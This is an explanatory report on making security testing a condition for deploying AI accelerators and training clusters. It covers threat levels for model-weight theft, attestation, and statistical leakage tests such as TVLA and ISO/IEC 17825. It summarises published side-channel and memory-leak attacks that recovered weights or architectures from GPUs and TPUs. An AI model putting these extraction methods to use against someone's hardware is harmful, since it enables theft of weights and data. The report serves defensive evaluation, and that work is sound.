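# Security testing of AI accelerators and training clusters as a condition of deployment

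## What would be checked, at which stages, and against whom

Under proposals to make security testing a condition of deployment, AI accelerators and training clusters would have to pass standard security tests before anyone put them to work. Accelerators are processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks, and training clusters join many of them into one system. The best-known accelerators are data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), such as NVIDIA's H100, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A release condition for hardware is a test that the machines must pass before a manufacturer sells them, a buyer accepts them or an operator gives them a certain job, whereas "release" in most writing on AI policy means the publication of a model.

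The main asset at stake is the model weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model works. Anyone who copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a frontier model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Someone who stole the weights would avoid the training cost and pay only to run the model.

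No agreed set of tests exists for this hardware. *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* (Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, 2025) found that the industry lacked a standard platform for checking the security of accelerators, since existing tools mostly test performance and general correctness. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, an IAPS policy report by Grunewald and Brass Gershovich, found no security standard specifically for AI data centres. It recommends that governments develop one and then write it into procurement and export requirements, which would make meeting the standard a condition of release.

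### The parts of an accelerator and a cluster

An accelerator's package contains compute cores, which do the multiplications and additions, and stacks of fast memory beside them, which hold the model's weights while it runs. A frontier model can take up terabytes, more than one package holds, so it is split across accelerators that exchange intermediate results over fast links such as NVIDIA's NVLink.

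A group of accelerators typically shares a server with a host processor, a CPU that fetches data and hands out tasks. The server also contains a management controller, a small separate computer that lets technicians restart the machine, read its temperatures or install new firmware remotely, even while the host is off. Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls a chip, and the vendor can update it after sale. It needs special care because an attacker who replaces it can switch off the chip's other protections, as Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) point out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. A main network connects the servers to one another and to storage, while the management controllers usually sit on a second network. IAPS lists both networks as routes an intruder could use to take weights out of the building.

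Some accelerators can prove to a remote party what code they are running. They use a root of trust, the small part of a chip that holds its identity keys and checks the first code to run. The manufacturer embeds a secret key in the silicon. At power-up, the root of trust verifies the vendor's signature on the firmware, and the chip records a cryptographic fingerprint of each piece of code as it loads. The chip then signs this record with a key that the host cannot read. The signed record, called an attestation, identifies the device and the code it has loaded. The recipient can check the signature without trusting the host, but the signature does not show whether the code has flaws.

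Attestation usually goes with a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor meant to keep data secret from the machine's operator. A company that rents accelerators can withhold the key that decrypts its weights until it receives a valid attestation.

Encryption protects weights on a disk or a cable, but an accelerator's cores have to compute on decrypted weights. Thiergart and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the accelerator receives encrypted weights, decrypts them internally, and encrypts whatever it returns to the host. Even then, the decrypted weights are in the accelerator's memory and pass through its cores while the model runs. In a cluster without these features, the weights may also be unencrypted in the host's memory and on the links between chips.

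A side channel is an unintended signal, such as power use, radio emission or timing, that depends on secret data. Side channels are a threat because a working chip handles data in unencrypted form, so someone who measures one may learn the secret without stealing a password or breaking a cipher.

### What the tests would protect

Security engineers sort their aims into confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a given hardware test usually covers only one or two of them.

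Confidentiality means that nobody reads weights, training data or computations without permission. Weights must be protected from copying. Training data can include private documents, code and customer records, and computations include the prompts, outputs and intermediate results that pass through the chip. Integrity means that nothing changes without permission. An altered weight can change a model's answers, and altered training data can plant a hidden behaviour in the model. A computation has integrity when the chip returns the correct result. Availability means that authorised users can reach their weights and data, and have working machines, when they need them. A saboteur can attack availability by crashing a cluster every few hours, without reading any confidential data.

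These aims can conflict. A chip that erases its keys when it detects tampering protects confidentiality, but it also lets a vandal with simple tools stop the work by tampering with the chip.

Existing guidance covers confidentiality, integrity and availability unevenly. RAND's report covers only the theft of model weights, not integrity or availability. The 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, written for the non-profit SL5 Task Force, names all three as objectives and extends them to research, software and the data that goes into and comes out of a model. A buyer who mainly fears sabotage therefore cannot rely on RAND's report alone to determine which tests are needed.

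### Three objects and four gates

An examiner can check a design, a finished chip or an assembled cluster. Design checks come early and can spare the manufacturer a costly second round of production, as Islam and colleagues note, but they scale poorly to large designs and generally cannot cover several attacks in combination. A finished chip runs at its real speed and gives off real signals, but the examiner can see little of what happens inside it. A cluster adds hosts, cables and management controllers, along with the mistakes people make when connecting them.

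Four moments suit a release condition, and the room for repair shrinks from one to the next.

| Gate | What the examiner has | What people can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory | The design files | Any circuit, at the price of engineering time |
| Sale | Finished chips | Firmware, settings and the claims made for the chip; new circuits need a new production run |
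| Acceptance by the buyer | Delivered chips and servers | Which units to keep, return or replace; firmware versions |
| Start of a sensitive workload | The assembled cluster | Software, configuration, network connections, the choice of machines, and whether to start at all |

The first gate, before tape-out, matters most for security features that must be built into the silicon, but the buyer is usually absent from it. These features take years to develop, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that a customer who gets involved after the architecture is settled can no longer influence it. Outsiders have even less access. Accelerator designs are proprietary, which IAPS says makes the hardware hard for independent researchers to study. A rule requiring a check before tape-out would therefore have to give somebody the right to see the design or accept the manufacturer's word.

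A condition on sale would also shift responsibility to the chipmaker, binding it directly even when customers hadn't asked for security measures. RAND wrote its measures for AI developers to carry out themselves, and the SL5 draft likewise relies on the organisation that buys and runs the hardware, which passes its requirements to the chipmaker by contract.

### Against whom: the SL1 to SL5 scale

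A test needs an assumed attacker, because any chip fails against someone with enough money and time. The usual scale is the five security levels that RAND published in 2024. Each level is defined by the attackers a system can probably stop, and includes all the measures of the levels below. The hardware measures in the right-hand column are a small part of a longer list that also covers staff, software and buildings.

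| Level | Attackers | Hardware measures that RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Recent devices with a root of trust |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | A record of every device on the network; a security review of suppliers |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Hardware only from reviewed, reputable makers; separate machines for weights |
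| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state agencies, which can mount over 100 a year | A source-code audit of all hardware; TEEs that withstand physical attack |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Advanced side-channel defences; mathematical verification of key components; extremely reliable or in-house suppliers |

A chip from a reputable maker with a sound root of trust and signed firmware meets the hardware requirements for SL3, even if nothing stops a person from opening the package or measuring its power use. The same chip fails at SL4 because it lacks physical protection, and at SL5 its side channels also count against it. The results differ because each level assumes a different opponent. At the top level, Thiergart and colleagues picture the equivalent of 1,000 people, with skills years ahead of public knowledge and up to $1 billion to spend over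 several years.

The literature disagrees about whether existing AI accelerators are designed to resist physical attacks. Islam and colleagues list such attacks among the threats that NVIDIA's H100 is built to resist. The SL5 draft says that makers of commercial accelerators exclude them from their threat models, and RAND made the same criticism of GPU TEEs in 2024. The second view is better supported, since Thiergart and colleagues cite NVIDIA's own technical documents for it. A buyer could accept this exclusion at SL3 but not at SL5.

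The scale has limits as a pass mark. It rates an organisation's whole system, so a chip can be good enough for SL5 but cannot deliver SL5 alone. RAND also says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts it interviewed largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Side-channel attacks were among the threats whose feasibility they disagreed about most. This disagreement is a problem for a hardware test because side channels are a large part of what separates SL5 from the levels below.

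Laboratories' security is well below SL5, the top level, which RAND judged unattainable in 2024. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. This is one person's guess, and the speaker acknowledged that no laboratory states its level publicly. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the scale to the know-how behind AI models, which hardware tests protect far less well because people can pass some of it on in a short conversation.

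### One accelerator, from design to first training run

An accelerator's first buyer might be a laboratory that wants to keep its next model from foreign intelligence services. The chip begins as a register-transfer-level (RTL) design, from which software tools generate the circuits. Before the design is sent for manufacture (tape-out), an examiner would check whether secret data can reach any place where an outsider could read it, and whether the design contains circuits that are not in its specification. The second check is for hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes made to a chip's circuits during design or manufacture. If the examiner found a forgotten debugging port that could read the identity keys, an engineer would delete it from the code, which would take a few days of work and retesting.

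Once the factory delivers the first chips, physical tests before sale check whether the chip matches its design and whether its power use, radio emissions or timing reveal what it computes. Suppose the root of trust draws slightly more power for some keys than for others. New firmware that inserts random delays may blur the signal, but it would not change the circuit. The maker could still sell the chip for work at SL3, where RAND asks for no side-channel defences, provided that it discloses the weakness. The laboratory faces a harder choice between waiting for the next version of the chip and paying for shielding and guards to keep a spy's instruments out of range.

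After the buyer decides to purchase, the chips pass through assemblers, freight firms and warehouses. When they arrive, the buyer checks whether they are the same chips that passed testing, whether anyone has since altered them or the boards around them, and whether the promised protections work. Thiergart and colleagues propose that the buyer test those protections on a sample. If a server's management controller carries firmware that the vendor never signed, the buyer returns the server.

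At the last gate, just before the run, the operator checks whether every machine that will receive data or weights is running approved code and whether the network connects only what it should. The run starts without any accelerator that cannot produce a valid attestation. Unlike the other three gates, the operator can repeat this one at every restart. Repeating it matters because the weights in a first run start as random numbers, worthless to a thief, and become valuable over the following weeks, while they are in the memory of chips that were checked before the run began.

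## How AI accelerators leak weights and data

Computation leaks information because it is a physical process. A chip stores each number as a row of bits, and its transistors draw a small burst of current whenever a bit changes. If a register (a tiny store inside a core) goes from 0110 to 0101, two bits change. If it goes from 0110 to 1001, all four do, and the chip draws slightly more current. The changing current also gives off a radio signal. Someone who measures the current or the signal learns a little about the numbers inside.

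Programs that share hardware can leak information to one another without any measuring instrument. They compete for the same links, memory and caches (small, fast memories that hold recently used data), so one user's work slows another's in a pattern that depends on what the first is computing. A finished job may also leave data in memory, where the next user can read it.

### Power use and radio emission

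A count of changed bits is a long way from a weight. The arithmetic of neural networks closes much of the gap. A layer multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the products, and because the chip cannot add them all at once, it keeps a running total:

$$s_j = s_{j-1} + w_j x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is an input, $w_j$ is the weight that multiplies it, and $s_j$ is the total after step $j$. An attacker who knows the inputs and the previous total can try every value of $w_j$, calculate how many bits each would change, and keep the value that best fits the measurements over many runs. A 16-bit weight has at most 65,536 possible values, few enough to try them all. Guessing two weights together would involve over four billion combinations, so the attack depends on isolating one weight at a time.

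In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) used this method on NVIDIA's Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano, small boards for devices such as smart cameras and drones. By their account, nobody had previously extracted a network's weights from a GPU by physical measurement. The attack required enough access to remove the heat sink, place a radio probe beside the chip and feed the network known inputs. They also had to know the network's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers), and they studied the leakage beforehand on identical hardware. Collecting traces from the Jetson Nano took ten days, and calculating each weight then took about six minutes. NVIDIA acknowledged the finding and advised users to prevent physical access.

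An attacker who does not know a model's architecture can steal the architecture first. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) did this on Google's Edge TPU, a chip for small devices that draws about two watts. They ran some 5,500 possible versions of a layer on the board, compared the radio emission of each with that of the victim model, kept the best match and moved to the next layer. Each candidate needed only one trace, and each layer took about three hours. Across 18 real models, they recovered the layer settings with 99.91% accuracy. A typical error was to count 963 outputs in a layer that had 965. They did not recover any weights. They too had physical access to the board, with its fan and heat sink removed, and could run their own models on it.

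BarraCUDA targeted the GPU's general-purpose cores. Large models mostly run on tensor cores, newer units built for multiplying matrices, which do more work at once and so add more noise to each weight's signal. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to tensor cores by exploiting this parallelism. A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, and many threads in a group multiply the same weight by different inputs. Predicting the whole group's power use matched the measurements better than predicting a single thread's. A network also reuses each weight at several moments in one run, and combining three of these moments cut the number of traces needed to recover one weight to about 10,000.

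| Experiment | Chip and sensor | Model | Traces | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvath and colleagues, BarraCUDA | Jetson Nano, probe on the board | Image network, 16-bit weights | At most 20 million | 9,564 parameters from two layers |
| Horvath and colleagues, BarraCUDA | Jetson Orin Nano, probe on the board | Image network, 8-bit weights | At most 3 million | 316 parameters from one layer |
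| Horvath and colleagues, Kraken | Jetson Orin Nano, probe over the bare chip | Two-layer image network, 8-bit weights | 100,000 to 300,000 on average | All 288 weights of one layer |
| Horvath and colleagues, Kraken | RTX 4090, antenna 100 cm away behind glass | Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model | 2 million | Three single weights narrowed down, with their neighbours assumed known |

Kraken's main advance over BarraCUDA is that it worked on tensor cores and at a faster clock speed. The Kraken paper contrasts its trace counts with the millions that BarraCUDA needed, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. BarraCUDA needed millions of traces mostly for 16-bit weights on the older board. For 8-bit weights on the Orin Nano, it also averaged about 300,000.

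The measurements on the RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, support a much weaker claim. The emissions clearly revealed how many tokens the model had generated, and statistical tests found that the signal depended on the weights. To recover a weight, Horvath and colleagues assumed they already knew the seven others that the chip adds into the same sum. That left 5,106 candidates for the eighth. The correct value ranked first in one of the three matrices they tried, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. Without knowing the other seven weights, they estimate, an attacker would face up to 2⁴⁴ candidates per weight, about 18 trillion, and would have to hold the rest of the sum constant, which may not be practical in a language model. They say that nobody could yet make practical use of the distant signal.

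Some power attacks need no physical access. Meyers (2026), in *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, studied FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can rewire after purchase. A customer who shares an FPGA can build a voltage sensor from its circuits and measure other customers' power use. Meyers used such sensors to reconstruct images and audio that a neighbour's network was processing. The method does not transfer directly to GPUs, because ordinary GPU customers cannot build circuits. Meyers also trained networks so that their power use revealed their output labels more clearly, without changing the hardware. How much a chip leaks therefore depends partly on the model, and a test that uses one harmless model may understate the leakage from another.

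### Contention on shared GPUs and links

A contention attack requires permission to run programs on the victim's machine, but no instruments. The survey by Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, describes such an attack on a GPU that serves several customers in turn. The delays around each switch between programs vary with the work the victim's program was doing. An attack called Leaky DNN used these delays to recover a model's architecture and layer dimensions.

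Giving each customer a separate GPU does not fully prevent leaks. In a server with several GPUs, a program on one can access another's memory over the links between them and compete for its cache. Mohammadi and colleagues report that an attack called Spy in the GPU-box used this contention to infer information about a model on a different GPU from the attacker's. Isolation tests therefore have to cover the assembled server, because a GPU that isolates its own users from each other may still leak information to another GPU in the same server.

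These attacks revealed architecture and layer sizes rather than weights. That is a serious loss for a laboratory whose architecture is secret, but a small one for a company running a published model. The attacker must also share hardware with the victim. A company that rents part of a server to answer customers' requests may share it with strangers, while a laboratory that uses an entire cluster for a training run is exposed only to its own staff and software.

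### Data left in memory

*LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) showed that programs on GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm could read data left behind by the previous program. The data stayed in local memory, a small scratch area beside each group of cores, which these GPUs did not reliably clear between programs. An attacker on the same machine needed no special privileges and could read the leftover data with a program of fewer than ten lines. The attack worked even when the victim's program ran in a separate container, a common way of keeping programs on one machine apart.

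On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a consumer card, each reading yielded about 5.5 megabytes. One query to a model with seven billion weights leaked 181 megabytes, enough for Sorensen and Khlaaf to reconstruct the model's reply with few errors. They did not have to steal the whole model, because they could identify which published model the victim was running from the leaked fragments of weights and then download it. After that, they needed only the four-kilobyte input to the model's last layer to repeat the final calculation. With a secret model, they would have had no copy to download. It also helped that they had replaced one routine in the victim's software with a version that kept the last layer's input in local memory. They describe this version as the more usual way to write such code.

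NVIDIA said its devices were not affected, and the NVIDIA card in the study returned only zeros. Sorensen and Khlaaf suggest that earlier research on similar leaks in NVIDIA's GPUs had already alerted the company. They also thought many cloud systems were probably safe, because providers rarely let two customers share a GPU and tend to divide its memory physically when they do. However, they could not confirm this from public documents. By February 2024, Apple had fixed some of its processors, Qualcomm had issued a patch for some devices and AMD was still looking for a remedy.

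Leftover data is far easier to test for than radio emission. One program fills local memory with a known number, and another looks for it afterwards. Sorensen and Khlaaf ran such programs on 11 devices and published them. They knew of no portable test suite that would catch even simple leaks. A test has to try to steal the data, because reading the code could mislead. One driver for AMD's GPUs used a separate program to wipe local memory, and an attacker's program could run before the wipe. An examiner who checked only that the driver contained a wipe would have passed it.

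### From small boards to data-centre chips

As of March 2026, when the Kraken paper came out, nobody appears to have published a way of extracting a large model's weights from a data-centre accelerator through its emissions. Kraken still called recovering every layer of a network a challenging problem, and the largest layer it recovered completely had 288 weights. Earlier attacks on bigger cards recovered less. Kurian and colleagues list one on NVIDIA's K40, an old server GPU, in which researchers combined radio emissions with memory-bus interception and recovered only the network's architecture.

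The biggest obstacle is the number of weights. Even a small language model such as Llama 3.2 1B has about a billion, some 100,000 times the BarraCUDA record. At six minutes per weight, one computer would need more than 11,000 years to recover them all. More computers would shorten this, because each weight can be calculated separately once the earlier ones in its sum are known. The number of measurements need not grow as fast as the number of weights, because a single trace can contain signals from every layer. Horvath and colleagues thought that they lacked the means to extract all the millions of weights in their own image network, but that a well-funded company or state could do it. No such judgement exists for a frontier model, which is many thousands of times larger.

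Parallel cores make an attack harder but may not prevent it. The Jetson Nano has one multiprocessor (a block of cores with its own scheduler) and the Orin Nano has eight, while a data-centre GPU has over a hundred. Horvath and colleagues argue that an attacker could place a probe over each busy multiprocessor and record them all at once, but they did not test this. For a frontier model, the attacker would also have to do this at every accelerator that holds part of the model.

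Batching, where the chip handles many requests at once, gave little protection in the laboratory. On the Orin Nano, a batch of 16 raised the number of traces needed from about 300,000 to 500,000. On the RTX 4090, the signal still depended on the weights at a batch size of 128. But in that measurement, all 128 requests were copies of one known input. A commercial server mixes requests from different users, and an attacker who cannot see them cannot calculate the running totals the method relies on. Real batches should therefore protect weights considerably better than these results suggest, although an insider who controls the inputs could remove that protection.

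None of these experiments involved a liquid-cooled chip. Liquid-cooled accelerators usually sit under a metal plate that carries coolant, and lifting it to place a probe would risk overheating the chip and drawing attention. The Kraken paper gives the same warning about removing the heat sink from an RTX 4090. Yet the best spots on the Jetson boards included the capacitors beside the chip, which a plate over the chip might leave exposed. The metal cases and racks of a data centre should also weaken distant signals, since Horvath and colleagues expect metal shielding to stop the leakage they measured from a distance. Measurements are needed to show how much signal remains around a cooled, working server.

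Training is harder to spy on than the use of a finished model, especially if the owner runs that model on machines outside a guarded building. Every experiment on weights relied on thousands or millions of runs with the same values. Training changes the weights at each step, so an attacker could not average out the noise before the value being measured changed.

Emissions are still worth taking seriously because a thief may need only part of the weights. Horvath and colleagues give the example of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adapts a published model to a new task with relatively little computation. The developer keeps each original matrix fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. A thief can download the original model and needs to steal only the new weights. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a typical thickness of eight, that means 65,536 weights instead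 of nearly 17 million.

Even with this saving, the attack would have to go beyond what published attacks have achieved. Adapting two such matrices in each of 32 layers would still produce over four million secret weights, more than 400 times the number that BarraCUDA recovered. The close-range attack on tensor cores also relied on setting most of the inputs to zero. Horvath and colleagues say this will not work on language models, because they convert text into fixed lists of numbers before the first multiplication. The saving also does not apply to a model that a laboratory trained from scratch, because the thief has no public base to start from.

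Cryptographic keys are a better target for side-channel attacks than the weights themselves. In common ciphers, a key has a few hundred bits at most and stays the same between uses, and researchers have used side channels to extract keys from smartcards and other small devices since the 1990s. An accelerator that receives encrypted weights must hold the key that decrypts them. A spy who recovered that key could decrypt a stolen copy of the entire model without having to recover any weights from the arithmetic. None of the experiments above examined an accelerator's key-handling circuits, although testing those circuits for leakage before deployment would offer the most protection for the least measurement.

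## Testing a finished chip for leakage

A laboratory can test a finished chip for side channels in two ways. It can try every known attack and see whether any of them recovers the secret, or it can check whether the chip's signals depend on the secret at all, without trying to recover it.

Laboratories that certify smartcards under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, test them by attacking them. As Azouaoui, Bellizia and colleagues explain in *A Systematic Appraisal of Side Channel Evaluation Strategies*, an industry group keeps a confidential list of attacks for evaluators to try, and a scoring system rates each by the time, skill and equipment it takes. A successful attack is clear evidence that the chip leaks, but a failed one may only mean that the evaluator picked the wrong attack or carried it out badly. The list also keeps growing, and in 2019 Whitnall and Oswald called this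 unsustainable in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*.

A leakage test does not need such a list. If a chip's signals did not depend on the secret in any way, no side-channel attack could work, including attacks nobody has invented yet. A laboratory can look only for certain kinds of dependence, with a limited number of measurements. But the procedure is much the same for every chip, so it is cheap, repeatable and easy to write into a release condition.

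### TVLA step by step

The best-known leakage test is Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA), which researchers at Cryptography Research, now part of the chip company Rambus, presented in 2011. They designed it for chips that encrypt data with a secret key. The main comparison works like this:

1. The examiner loads a key, and the chip encrypts the same chosen input thousands of times. An instrument records a trace of each encryption.
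2. With the same key, the chip encrypts a new random input each time. The examiner mixes fixed and random inputs in random order, so that a chip that slowly warms up does not appear to leak.
3. The examiner divides both sets of traces in half and puts one half of each aside.
4. At every point in time along the remaining traces, the examiner compares the average signal for the fixed input with the average for the random inputs.
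5. The examiner repeats the comparison on the traces set aside. The chip fails if both runs show a significant difference at the same point and in the same direction.

The comparison at each point uses Welch's t-statistic:

$$t = \frac{\bar{X}_F - \bar{X}_R}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_F^2}{n_F} + \dfrac{s_R^2}{n_R}}}$$

Here $\bar{X}_F$ and $\bar{X}_R$ are the average signals for the fixed and random inputs, $s_F$ and $s_R$ are their standard deviations (how widely single traces scatter around the average), and $n_F$ and $n_R$ are the numbers of traces. The fraction divides the difference between the averages by the difference that chance alone would typically produce.

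The usual rule is that a point leaks if t is above 4.5 or below −4.5. At a point with no leak, a value that extreme occurs by chance about seven times in a million (Mikulec, Breier and Hou, *Beyond TVLA*, 2026). Writers on TVLA often round this probability to 0.00001.

The result depends heavily on the number of traces. Suppose the fixed traces average 100.3 units at some point and the random ones 100.0, with a standard deviation of 10 in both sets. The chip passes with 10,000 traces of each kind, which give a t of 2.1, but fails with 100,000 of each, which give a t of 6.7.

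TVLA also includes comparisons that help locate a leak. The examiner knows the key and the inputs, and so can calculate any internal value and sort the random-input traces by, say, one bit of it. Saarinen (2023), in *PQC Side-Channel Leakage Assessments in the Semiconductor Industry*, points out that a laboratory can record traces once and sort them in many ways. Saarinen works for PQShield, which designs cryptographic circuits.

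### How many traces a test needs

A leakage test can raise a false alarm on a harmless chip or miss a real leak. Statisticians write α for the probability of a false alarm at one point and β for the probability of missing a leak of a given size there. The power of the test, 1 − β, is its chance of finding that leak. Whitnall and Oswald give a formula that connects these probabilities to the number of traces:

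$$N = \frac{4\,(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2}{d^2}$$

N is the total number of traces in both sets. The leak size d is the difference between the two sets' averages divided by the standard deviation of single traces. Each z value is the number of standard deviations from the centre of the normal curve at which a tail of the given probability begins.

For α = 0.00001 and 80% power, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 4.42 and $z_\beta$ is 0.84. The square of their sum is about 27.7, and four times that is about 111. Dividing 111 by d² gives the number of traces needed to detect a leak, which is about 11,000 for d = 0.1 and about 1.1 million for d = 0.01.

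To see which leaks matter, Whitnall and Oswald attacked the AES cipher on three simple, easily attacked chips and measured the leaks that revealed parts of the key. The weakest of these leaks had a d of about 0.04. Better-protected chips leak less. Whitnall and Oswald cite successful attacks on protected hardware that used up to 500 million traces, and they propose d = 0.001 as a realistic size for the weakest leaks that an attacker can exploit. By the formula, finding a leak that small would take about 111 million traces.

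Recent practice falls between these figures. *Side-Channel Analysis of the RP2350 Challenge 2* (2026) recorded 1.5 million traces per set on a small commercial chip with several side-channel defences, enough to detect a leak of about d = 0.006 at a given point. The chip's leakage clearly exceeded the 4.5 threshold, which the paper judged unacceptable for such a sophisticated design.

### The 2016 standard and its critics

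The international standard ISO/IEC 17825 (2016) made a version of TVLA the official test for cryptographic modules, the devices or circuits that store keys and encrypt data. It covers levels 3 and 4 of a scale for such modules, which is unrelated to RAND's SL3 and SL4. It required 10,000 traces at level 3 and 100,000 at level 4.

The text did not specify what these numbers counted. Whitnall and Oswald read them as traces per input class, divided between the first run and the repeat. On that reading, each run has an N of 10,000 at level 3 and 100,000 at level 4. With TVLA's usual threshold and 80% power, a run can detect leaks with a d as small as about 0.105 at level 3 and 0.033 at level 4. Level 3 would therefore often miss the weaker leaks that Whitnall and Oswald exploited on ordinary chips.

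Their most serious complaint was about false alarms. According to them, the standard set α at 0.05 instead of TVLA's 0.00001. A trace has hundreds or thousands of points, and each is another chance of a false alarm. If m points are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a single run is

$$1 - (1 - \alpha)^m$$

The repeat run helps, because a false alarm now has to occur at the same point twice and in the same direction. That probability is

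$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\right)^m$$

For a harmless chip and a trace of 1,000 independent points, the formulas give these results:

| α at each point | False alarm in one run | False alarm at the same point in both runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Almost certain | 71% |
| 0.00001 | 1% | 1 in 20 million |
| 0.00005 (0.05 divided by 1,000) | 5% | About 1 in 800,000 |

So even with the repeat, a test at 0.05 would fail most harmless chips. The last row shows the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable overall risk by the number of comparisons. Whitnall and Oswald recommend this correction instead of the repeat run, which uses half the traces.

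In *Applicability of ISO Standard Side-Channel Leakage Tests to NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Saarinen describes the 2016 rule differently, with a fixed threshold of 4.5. Whitnall and Oswald's version is better supported, because they cite the clause that sets α at 0.05. If Saarinen is right, false alarms largely disappear but missed leaks become more common. At level 3, a single run has a 52% chance of finding a leak of d = 0.04 at a given point if α is 0.05, but less than a 1% chance if α is 0.00001, which roughly corresponds to a threshold of 4.5.

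A chip fails if even one point leaks, so the chance of finding at least one leak matters more than the chance at each point. Whitnall and Oswald worked through an example with 30 such leaks in a trace of 1,400 points. A single level 3 run was almost certain to find at least one of them at the lax setting, but had only a 21% chance at the strict one. The strict setting also worked at level 4.

They also criticised the standard's coverage. It used one key and very few fixed inputs to represent all the others. It examined each point separately and compared only averages, so it could not detect a leak that changed the spread of the signal but not its average. Such leaks can come from masking, a common defence that splits each secret number into random parts, none of which reveals anything by itself.

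The false-alarm rate can rise further if evaluators check the results while they are still collecting traces. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *The Price of Peeking*, measured this effect on recordings from a chip running a modern encryption scheme. They assigned the traces to two groups at random, so any difference the test flagged was a false alarm. The 4.5 rule gave false alarms in 0.0% to 4.7% of trials with one check at the end, and in 2.7% to 12.9% with repeated checks. All the recordings came from one device, so the percentages may not hold for others.

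Feretzakis and Papaspyridis propose a test whose results evaluators can check as often as they like. The test is like a gambler betting on which of two traces belongs to which group. If the chip does not leak, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever turning one dollar into twenty, so reaching twenty is evidence of a leak. In their comparisons, the method stopped early when a leak was strong, but it needed 1.7 to 2.4 times as many traces as a test of fixed length. A release condition can require fewer traces by fixing their number in advance and forbidding early verdicts.

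### What the 2024 edition changed

Under the second edition of ISO/IEC's *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules* (2024), laboratories calculate the number of traces instead of using a fixed number. Saarinen described the method from a 2021 working draft, which set the weakest leak that a laboratory must be able to find at d = 0.04 for level 3 and d = 0.01 for level 4. The laboratory derives the number of traces and the threshold from this value and the acceptable error rates, with a Bonferroni correction. The draft values may have changed before publication, so a buyer should check them against the annex of the published edition.

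This method answers the complaint about false alarms and largely answers the one about missed leaks. For a trace of 1,000 points with one leak, and error rates of 5% for both false alarms and misses, Whitnall and Oswald calculate that the laboratory needs about 81,000 traces for d = 0.04. The same formula gives 1.3 million for d = 0.01 and 130 million for their weakest leaks, at d = 0.001, which remain too weak to detect at either level.

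Coverage has improved much less. The required power and radio tests still look for first-order leakage, which appears at individual points in a measurement. Timing tests cover slightly more, because laboratories must now compare the variation in running times as well as the average. Testing also covers a key only while the chip is computing with it, not while the key is moving between parts of the chip.

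ISO/IEC acknowledge in the new edition that the method can give no more than low to medium assurance, because the laboratory works only with the inputs and outputs at the module's boundary. They add that attackers with more resources may still break a module that has passed. An AI laboratory that wants protection at SL5 would therefore need a pass under this standard as a minimum, followed by much more testing.

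Under the standard, when a laboratory cannot measure a side channel and gives an accepted reason, the module passes that part of the test. If regulators applied this rule to accelerators without changes, a liquid-cooled accelerator could pass because its metal plate left the examiner nowhere to put a probe, even though a patient attacker might still find a way to measure the leakage.

### Leaks without attacks, and attacks without detected leaks

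A failed test does not prove that anyone can steal the secret, because the signal may depend on data that is not secret. Saarinen found this problem with newer encryption schemes, whose private keys contain parts that anybody can derive from public information. A simple comparison of fixed and random keys detects those parts, so it fails even a chip that protects the parts that are secret.

The dependence may also be real but too weak or too tangled for an attacker to use, as with the radio signal that Horvath and colleagues measured at a distance from an RTX 4090. *Rosita* (2019), a paper on automatically removing leaks from encryption software, states that, in general, a positive result reveals little about whether an attacker could exploit the leak.

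A passing result can be just as misleading. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, published an AES program that combined masking with shuffling, which performs operations in random order. Preliminary TVLA-style tests found no leak in 100,000 measurements. Azouaoui and colleagues report that Bronchain and Standaert then used fewer than 2,000 measurements to narrow the key down from 2¹²⁸ possibilities to under 2³², few enough for a computer to try them all.

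They succeeded because they attacked each defence separately and combined information from many moments, whereas the test had looked for differences in the average at single moments. They had also read the source code, which was public, and had practised on a chip whose keys and random numbers they knew. A thief might lack this knowledge, and Azouaoui and colleagues say that the attack becomes much harder without it.

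Because of these cases, Whitnall and Oswald warn against using the number of traces in a leakage test to measure how well a chip resists attack. An attacker who knows what to look for usually needs fewer traces than an examiner who is looking for any leak. *Rosita++* (2021), a follow-up to *Rosita*, adds that a pass applies only to the fixed inputs and the number of traces the examiner used. Other inputs or more traces might reveal a leak.

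### Adapting the test to an accelerator

A laboratory could use ISO/IEC 17825 mostly unchanged to test the circuits that store an accelerator's keys and decrypt its weights, because these circuits function as a cryptographic module. The laboratory would need an extra test if the chip sends keys from its root of trust to decryption circuits elsewhere, since the standard does not cover keys in transit. The rest of the chip needs a different test, because its secrets are not keys.

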